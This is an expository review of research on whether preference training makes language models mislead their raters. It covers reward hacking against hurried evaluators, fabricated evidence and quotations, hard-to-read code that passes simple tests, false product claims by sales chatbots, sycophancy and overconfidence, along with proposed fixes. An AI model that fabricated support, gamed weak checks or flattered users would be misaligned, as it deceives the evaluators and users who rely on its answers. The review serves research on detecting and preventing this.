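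The training score is even less informative, because it can rise when nothing has improved. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that with half of the preference data corrupted, choosing outputs by reward did no better than choosing at random, although the reported scores kept rising. Best-of-N selection raises the score even when scores are random. If they follow a standard normal distribution unrelated to quality, the best of 10 averages 1.54 and the best of 100 averages 2.51. Wu also secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so the human judgements behind the score may not be very stable.

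### Timed readers and programmers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could determine $R^*$ automatically. QuALITY contains questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Several people, working without a time limit, agreed on the answers. For each question, Wen and colleagues kept the right option and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS contains programming problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem.

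The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for the reading task and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained the models to imitate example answers, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. Two of these were reward models for the reading task. One was specific to the task and fitted to human verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study. The other was general and fitted to preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in their pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as evaluators' verdicts correlated with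 each other (0.63), while true correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and nobody judged the same question twice. They rated their confidence that each output was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. The study used 250 questions for each task.

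| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the rise.

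The reading evaluators were poor judges even before reinforcement learning. Their error rate was above 40%, when guessing between the two options would give 50%. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so in three minutes they could only search it. After reinforcement learning with the task-specific reward model, their error rate was above 50%. It had risen by 15.6 percentage points, while approval rose by only 6.0. If correctness did not change at all, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 percentage points as a share of all outputs and approved right answers fell by 4.8, so the evaluators also became worse at recognizing right answers.

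Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible people could have produced the result. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and 90% in programming. The programming result comes from only ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049). The evaluators also did not put in less effort. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

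The researchers also trained models directly on the accurate reward $R^*$ and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. On reading questions, the models' arguments for their answers were often unconvincing because the reward ignored them, and many evaluators said they were unsure. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. These results suggest that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise in false positives.

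### How wrong answers got past the evaluators

Wen and colleagues compared the model outputs with the evaluators' written reasons for their verdicts. The reading model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning, but the evidence it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with fabricated statistics on the economic benefits. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that did not support its answer, which can mislead even a reader who checks that the quotation is genuine.

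Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by defending A at the start and B at the end. Training made them more consistent, which removed the sign of error that a hurried reader was most likely to catch. The remaining mistakes were subtler, such as faulty inferences about cause and effect.

Something similar happened with the programs. In one case, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators found them harder to follow and relied on tests instead. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators usually looked for first, such as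 reading past the end of a list.

Developers could in principle look for such errors in a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, scoring 99.3% where guessing would score 50%. On the model trained with the two-test reward, the probe was not much better than guessing. A detector's success at catching deliberately planted deception is therefore weak evidence that it will catch misleading outputs that arise from training on a flawed reward.

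### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it. When they reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model, the training score again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original researchers' published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

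A possible reason is that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed on the rest would be correct about 56% of the time, so training had little room to improve correctness.

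The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but not the story. It therefore could not check the argument against the story or penalize a quotation for being invented. The task-specific reward model had not seen the stories during training either. Such a reward model can respond to how an argument sounds, and perhaps to which option seems more likely in general, but not to what the story says.

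Chandna and colleagues say the original paper does not mention these features of the experiment. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, even though the language model received part of it. A reader could easily have taken both omissions for shorthand.

They then repaired the general-reward experiment. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process much longer texts, asked for the reasoning before the answer rather than after, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the training score rose with it. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. On this evidence, preference training can make answers considerably more correct when the grader and the model both have the relevant facts.

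The repair covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they measured correctness but not how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. They also changed several things at once. To separate the effects, they kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the model needed the story to learn the task, but the reward hacking did not return. This result doesn't support their claim that the original hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information, since the old model or the old prompts must also have contributed.

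The treatment of quotations may help explain the result. The new prompts described a check that marks quotations matching the story word for word, and told the reward model not to trust any others. These marks could keep made-up quotations from raising the score, even when the grader can't see the story. The result also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues looked for a rising score with falling accuracy, but the original hypothesis requires only that the score rise without a matching gain in correctness. A run in which the score rose while accuracy stayed near chance would fit that hypothesis.

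The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that are harder for people to read. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not rerun this experiment, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

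### What the original result still shows

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wrote that people with little time can't check every argument against a long text, so a reward model without access to the text simulates a realistic judge. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended because they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples, or explicitly rewarded deception.

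This is a better defence of the reward model than of the shortened stories. Some judges are hurried, and developers do train on their verdicts. But the evaluators in the study could search the passage, so a reward model without the passage has less information than the people it stands for. In the earlier debate studies that the researchers cite as precedent, judges without the full text had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations. A judge's lack of time is also no reason to shorten the story for the model that has to answer. The shortened stories instead simulate a developer with too little computing power.

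The re-examination gives no reason to doubt that people approved more of these models' wrong outputs after training. It does undermine the claim that the reading experiment followed standard practice, and with it any estimate of how much ordinary preference training misleads people. In most cases the reading model could not find out the right answer and its grader could not tell whether its answer was right, so training on approval could reward little besides persuasiveness.

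The missing information affects the programming result less, but that result is also less directly about preferences. The reward was a fixed rule that imitated hasty testing. The model learned to pass simple tests, and this misled evaluators who relied on such tests. The result is good evidence about weak checks in general, including the automatic ones used in RLVR, but it does not show that a reward model fitted to people's choices would have the same effect.

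Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in production systems trained on feedback from users. They question how strong the incentive is when developers rely on hired annotators. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, including Fluri, 2026) argues more broadly that many studies attributing human-like misbehaviour to models need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

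Training could also make answers more correct and, when they are wrong, more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the repaired experiment, while the share of wrong answers that people accept rises from 41% to 65%, as in the original one. Accepted wrong answers would fall from about 21% of all outputs to 18%, so users would be misled slightly less often. But a user who received a wrong answer would be much less likely to notice. The repaired experiment can't rule this out, because nobody judged its outputs.

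### When the model has the facts and the rater does not

The missing story leaves open whether training would favour misleading answers from a model that does have the facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots in such a setting. A customer asks about three products and can see at most their prices, while the chatbot has a table of their features. The customer chooses a product or buys nothing, then rates the conversation. The researchers scored the outcome separately:

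$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing,}\\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the customer's requirement,}\\ p_{\min}/p & \text{if it meets the requirement.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the price paid and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement. If a customer needs an 8K television and pays 1,000 euros for one when the cheapest costs 800, the utility is 0.8.

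When the ratings came right after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction while utility fell, eventually below zero. One trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A larger language model simulated the customer and gave the ratings, so this part of the study does not show how human ratings would have affected the training.

The researchers then let the simulated customer learn something about the outcome of the purchase before giving a rating. To see why this helps, let $s$ stand for the facts about the products and $z$ for the customer's state of mind after the conversation. The two kinds of rating approximate different averages:

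$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)].$$

The first rating uses the customer's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot can influence by exaggerating. The second uses a distribution $P$ that does not depend on what the chatbot said, so exaggeration raises the rating only if it leads the customer to a better purchase. Training on ratings given with hindsight raised both utility and satisfaction. In an online study, human participants also had better outcomes and were more satisfied with the chatbots trained this way. The chatbots had the feature table under both kinds of rating, which suggests that the difference in results came from what the rater knew.

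In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the claims of the chatbots trained on immediate ratings. They varied what the feature table showed about the cheapest product and used another language model to classify the claims. The figures below are for Llama-3-8b.

| What the table said about the feature | Chatbot claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
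| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To test whether the model still had the right information, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Training changed these probabilities less than it changed the claims to customers. By this measure, the chatbot often still had the right information when it made a false claim. The probabilities are an indirect measure of what a model "believes", but the rise in false claims about absent features does not depend on them. A lack of information might explain the reading model's errors, but it can't explain these claims, because the table stated that the feature was missing.

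Preference training does not always make text more persuasive, even when persuasion is the goal. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people read texts on ten divisive issues and measured how far their attitudes moved. One model was trained on examples of persuasive arguments. A second also received a variant of DPO, using pairs in which one argument had changed readers' minds more than the other. The attitude shifts these two models produced differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, whereas training on persuasive examples had added 0.30.

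This is weak evidence against the finding about wrong answers. With about 167 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. GPT-4's texts changed readers' attitudes no more than a neutral text did, which suggests that attitudes were hard to change in this setting. Readers who won't change their minds about the Supreme Court may still accept a wrong answer about a passage they haven't had time to read.

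## Does preference training teach models to agree and to sound certain?

Raters may approve of an answer because it agrees with the user or sounds certain, though neither makes it more likely to be correct. Sycophancy means adjusting an answer to please or agree with the user in ways that make it less truthful. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the model had to invent support for its own errors, whereas a sycophantic model often only has to go along with an error the user has already made.

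### A convincing reply or a correction

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave the same argument more favourable feedback if the user claimed to like it. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

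All five assistants were trained on human feedback, but that does not prove that the feedback was responsible. The researchers looked at what raters had rewarded in one of Anthropic's preference datasets. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these labels predicted the rater's choice correctly on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

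A more direct test had a user state one of 266 common misconceptions and ask for a comment, and the reward model behind Claude 2 scored several replies. The researchers produced a persuasive sycophantic reply by generating 4,096 candidates and keeping the one that another reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored this reply higher than a correction without reasons 95% of the time, though part of that margin may reflect a preference for more detailed replies. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

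Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to someone else's mistaken belief, so the experiment tested whether a convincing falsehood could fool them, not whether they liked hearing their own views confirmed.

Best-of-N selection had mixed effects. When the Claude 2 reward model selected from up to 32 replies by an ordinary model, two of the three measured kinds of sycophancy decreased. In another test, researchers told a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. The reward model selected a sycophantic reply for about 75% of these misconceptions, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge of truth. So for about half of them, the reward model selected a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.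 Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but some sycophancy was present before it began.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising for reward makes a model agree more. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and let $a$ be the share of the starting model's replies that agree. In the simplest case, every agreeing reply scores $\Delta$ points more than every correction. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the new share is

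$$a'=\frac{a\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{a\,e^{\Delta/\beta}+1-a}.$$

If a model agrees with falsehoods 30% of the time before training, and agreement raises the reward by one point, the share rises to 54% with $\beta=1$ and to 76% with $\beta=0.5$, because a lower $\beta$ penalises change less. If agreement lowers the reward by one point, the share falls to 14% with $\beta=1$. With the one-point bonus and $\beta=1$, a model that starts at 1% would rise to only 2.7%, so a model that rarely agrees with falsehoods at the start is fairly safe from a mildly biased reward.

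Real scores vary within each group, so the outcome depends on each group's average of $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives extra weight to the highest scores. A few agreeing replies with very high scores can therefore increase agreement even if corrections score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues also generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The same reward model can therefore have either effect, which would explain the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues. This also makes results from a single reward model hard to generalise. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that training against one public reward model, Starling-RM, made a model's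 feedback on poems only slightly more sycophantic.

### When the users do the rating

Paid annotators usually judge replies to other people's questions, while users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own and may believe a misconception those questions contain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on users' ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people, but they did not test this.

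OpenAI added user ratings of this kind to the training of GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, in an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as well as changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

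OpenAI's automated tests before release had looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

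The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between paired replies, and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to win clicks by agreeing will do well on these measures. Only some of the expert testers had sensed a problem, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval.

Still, the episode is weaker evidence about user feedback than its fame suggests, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no measurements of their separate effects, and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction resembles the hindsight ratings that worked for Liang and colleagues.

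Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared datasets from different kinds of raters. They used a language model to score how strongly each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. In tests, the model's scores matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

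| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| ChatbotArena: people using the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and part of it is harmless, because a good response to a true claim should agree. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. ChatbotArena's users favoured validation of bad moral claims far more than the annotators did (last column), which fits the conjecture about users. When the stakes were high, the gap widened in ChatbotArena (from 7.8 to 16.3 points) and narrowed in HH-RLHF (from 12.5 to 2.9). On contested factual claims, however, the crowd workers favoured agreement slightly more than ChatbotArena's users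 did. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions to raters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If sycophancy came mainly from preference training, models should show much less of it before that stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The percentages below are for the base model, then the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), then the model after preference training.

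| Sycophantic behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Adopting the user's stated opinion | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validating the user when giving advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects on opinions and advice. After preference training, a final stage of RLVR raised OLMo 3's score on opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%, one of the largest late increases, even though that stage rewards verifiable answers.

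Yang and colleagues conclude that the developers' choice of training data may matter more than raters' preferences. Their results show that the behaviour often appears at a stage other than preference training. But human preferences may still be partly responsible, because they can influence the example answers a model learns from. OpenAI, for instance, describes its examples as written by humans or existing models. If an existing model has already learned to please raters, a new model that imitates it could pick up the habit before its own preference training begins.

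The dispute is also about what to measure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of models from five families and distinguished two behaviours. In one, the user's claim comes with the question, as in many cue tests. Every base model already gave weight to such claims, and gave more to a professor's than to those of a stranger with a record of mistakes. In the other, the user objects after the model has answered. When the user only expressed doubt, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every later version gave them up more often than its base model.

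This last result seems to contradict the first row of the table, where the base models gave in 59–78% of the time. One likely reason is that the two studies applied different kinds of pressure. Yao and colleagues used an objection with no argument, while Yang and colleagues used four rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. A model that keeps its answer after a simple objection may still change it when shown a fabricated source. Yao and colleagues also checked only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, while Yang and colleagues had a language model judge free-form replies.

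In both studies, the effect of preference training depended on the recipe. It made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer and the OLMo models more likely to do so.

Other 2026 experiments found sources of sycophancy that involve no human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that played those values down. They deliberately picked values likely to favour sycophancy, so the result shows that this can happen but not that it is typical. Across 14 models that received no further training, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had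 no evidence of a broad increase.

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the test behind the first row of the table, notes that the test varies the timing and strength of the pushback at once. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, write that researchers label responses sycophantic without checking whether people perceive them that way.

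### Why a confident tone earns approval

Agreement appeals to a rater who already holds the belief, while a confident tone can influence anyone who doesn't check the facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to rate the overall quality of model outputs and another to mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although they matter more to a reader who relies on the text.

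The researchers then told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the crowd workers who rated the outputs. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive outputs. By the researchers' count, cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and claimed less, but the crowd workers thought they contained more.

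Asking raters to look specifically for factual errors therefore does not remove the bias, because tone affects what they find. First impressions may also play a part. Crowd workers reported more factual errors in responses that the researchers had paired with the wrong prompt, although being irrelevant does not make a statement false.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may tend to sound more assertive, so the correlation alone does not prove that raters reward tone. The evidence about the effect of training is even weaker. Llama 2, trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

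### Firmer answers, but not always better ones

A model's tone is not the only sign of its certainty, since it also assigns a probability to each possible answer. Yao and colleagues measured how firmly a model held its answer $\hat a$ against another option $x$ by the difference

$$\text{gap}=\log p(\hat a)-\log p(x).$$

A model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.2 has a log-probability gap of 1.1. A second model, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, has a gap of 4.6. If the user's suggestion of $x$ reduces each gap by 2, the first model switches to the user's answer and the second does not, although the suggestion influenced both equally.

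Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by 2 to 20. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 points on the other. On a broad set of exam questions, the released models typically gave their answers a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Models this confident switch answers less often when the question contains a wrong suggestion, which can look like resistance to sycophancy, but they are also less likely to correct a mistake when the user is right.

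Being firmer did not help the post-trained models much in conversation, so the same training can make a model both surer of its answers and quicker to abandon them. When the user included "I think the answer is X" with the question, the models switched from a correct answer to X 12–52% of the time. When the user said it after the model had answered, they switched 61–100% of the time.

A model can sound firm and still be well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Yao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report among earlier findings that post-training damages the good calibration of base models on multiple-choice questions. That damage is to the model's internal probabilities. Research from the same year found that when RLHF models stated their confidence in words, it was better calibrated than those probabilities. The newer measurements come mostly from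 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answer without reasoning first, so they don't show how well the largest systems of 2026 are calibrated.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Replacing raters with an answer checker removes the influence of tone, but it creates a different incentive to sound certain. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average. Guessing is therefore always better than admitting ignorance, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score.

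Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. Suppose that the answer is right with probability $p$. With probability $p$ the model then earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and otherwise it loses $q^2$. The expected reward is

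$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns $p^2$ on average. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.49, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. Claiming certainty about a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns about $-0.90$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

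Both terms are necessary. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence, and receive no penalty. An answer with an honest confidence of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.21. Not every standard penalty can replace the Brier penalty. With the logarithmic score, an answer with an honest confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still gets a reward of zero.

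Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other question sets: accuracy | Six other question sets: calibration error |
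|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 37% of the questions wrong. Its calibration error was also 37%, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer. That error had still fallen during training, because the model's accuracy rose closer to its confidence. On the other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. The combined reward avoided this with almost no loss of accuracy.

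The comparison with the right-or-wrong reward is somewhat uneven, because the model trained on that reward was not trained to state its confidence. The second model in the third row is a fairer comparison. It came close on HotpotQA and the other question sets, but it has to run alongside the first model. Asking the right-or-wrong model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

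A well-calibrated model may still be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, as the earlier example of random guessing at 25% confidence showed. A better test of this ability is to pick one right and one wrong answer at random and see which has the higher stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time with the combined reward, compared with 50%, the rate expected by chance, with the right-or-wrong reward.

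The model's calibration error on unfamiliar questions is still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. In mathematics, a version that first learned from example analyses of uncertainty was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. The method also needs a reliable way to decide whether an answer is right. If $c$ came from a hurried rater instead, the model would get the highest reward by stating the probability that the rater will approve.

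## Does grading each step work better than grading the answer?

Grading each step can catch mistakes that cancel out and leave a correct answer, which checking only the answer would miss. But step labels cost far more than an answer key. Whether they are worth the cost depends on whether a developer wants more right answers or sounder reasoning behind the answers that are right. The evidence for step grading is stronger when the aim is sounder reasoning.

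### Similar answers, sounder steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process feedback on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome feedback, which checks only the final answer, they prompted the model with five worked examples, had it write many solutions to each training problem, and trained it on the solutions with the right answer. They also trained the same model to imitate human-written solutions, which they count as process feedback because a person wrote every step.

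At test time, each model generated 96 solutions to a problem, and the system chose an answer by majority vote or with a reward model. The outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) estimates after each step whether the final answer will be right, and was trained on labels from the answer key. The process-supervised reward model (PRM) was trained on annotators' labels for each step.

| Training | Chosen by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
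|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning against the ORM, without human solutions | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
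| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When answers were chosen the same way, the two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the models that had imitated human steps made far fewer mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. The paper's headline result, a fall in this second kind of error from 14.0% to 3.4%, is easy to misread. The 14.0% comes from PaLM-540B, an earlier and much larger model that had only seen examples in its prompt, and the 3.4% comes from a model trained against the ORM, not the PRM. The fall from 12.4% to 4.4% in the table is a better measure of what human steps added.

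The ORM did so well because it had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for such a model than working out the answer. Training on answers works in arithmetic because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. They warn that it may not work elsewhere, since manipulating a user, for example, can raise the user's reported satisfaction.

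The step-error figures are also noisy, because they come from only 200 solutions per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if one was enough. The differences among the last few rows of the table are too small to mean anything. Answer-only training also didn't noticeably worsen the steps of a model that began with good ones. A model that imitated human solutions and then trained on answers alone made step errors in only 3.7% of its right answers when the ORM chose among its solutions.

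Uesato and colleagues give another argument for process feedback, which their experiment could not test. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction can get more reward by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead scores each action when it happens, a later change in preferences does not affect that score, so training does not reward the assistant for causing the change.

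### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

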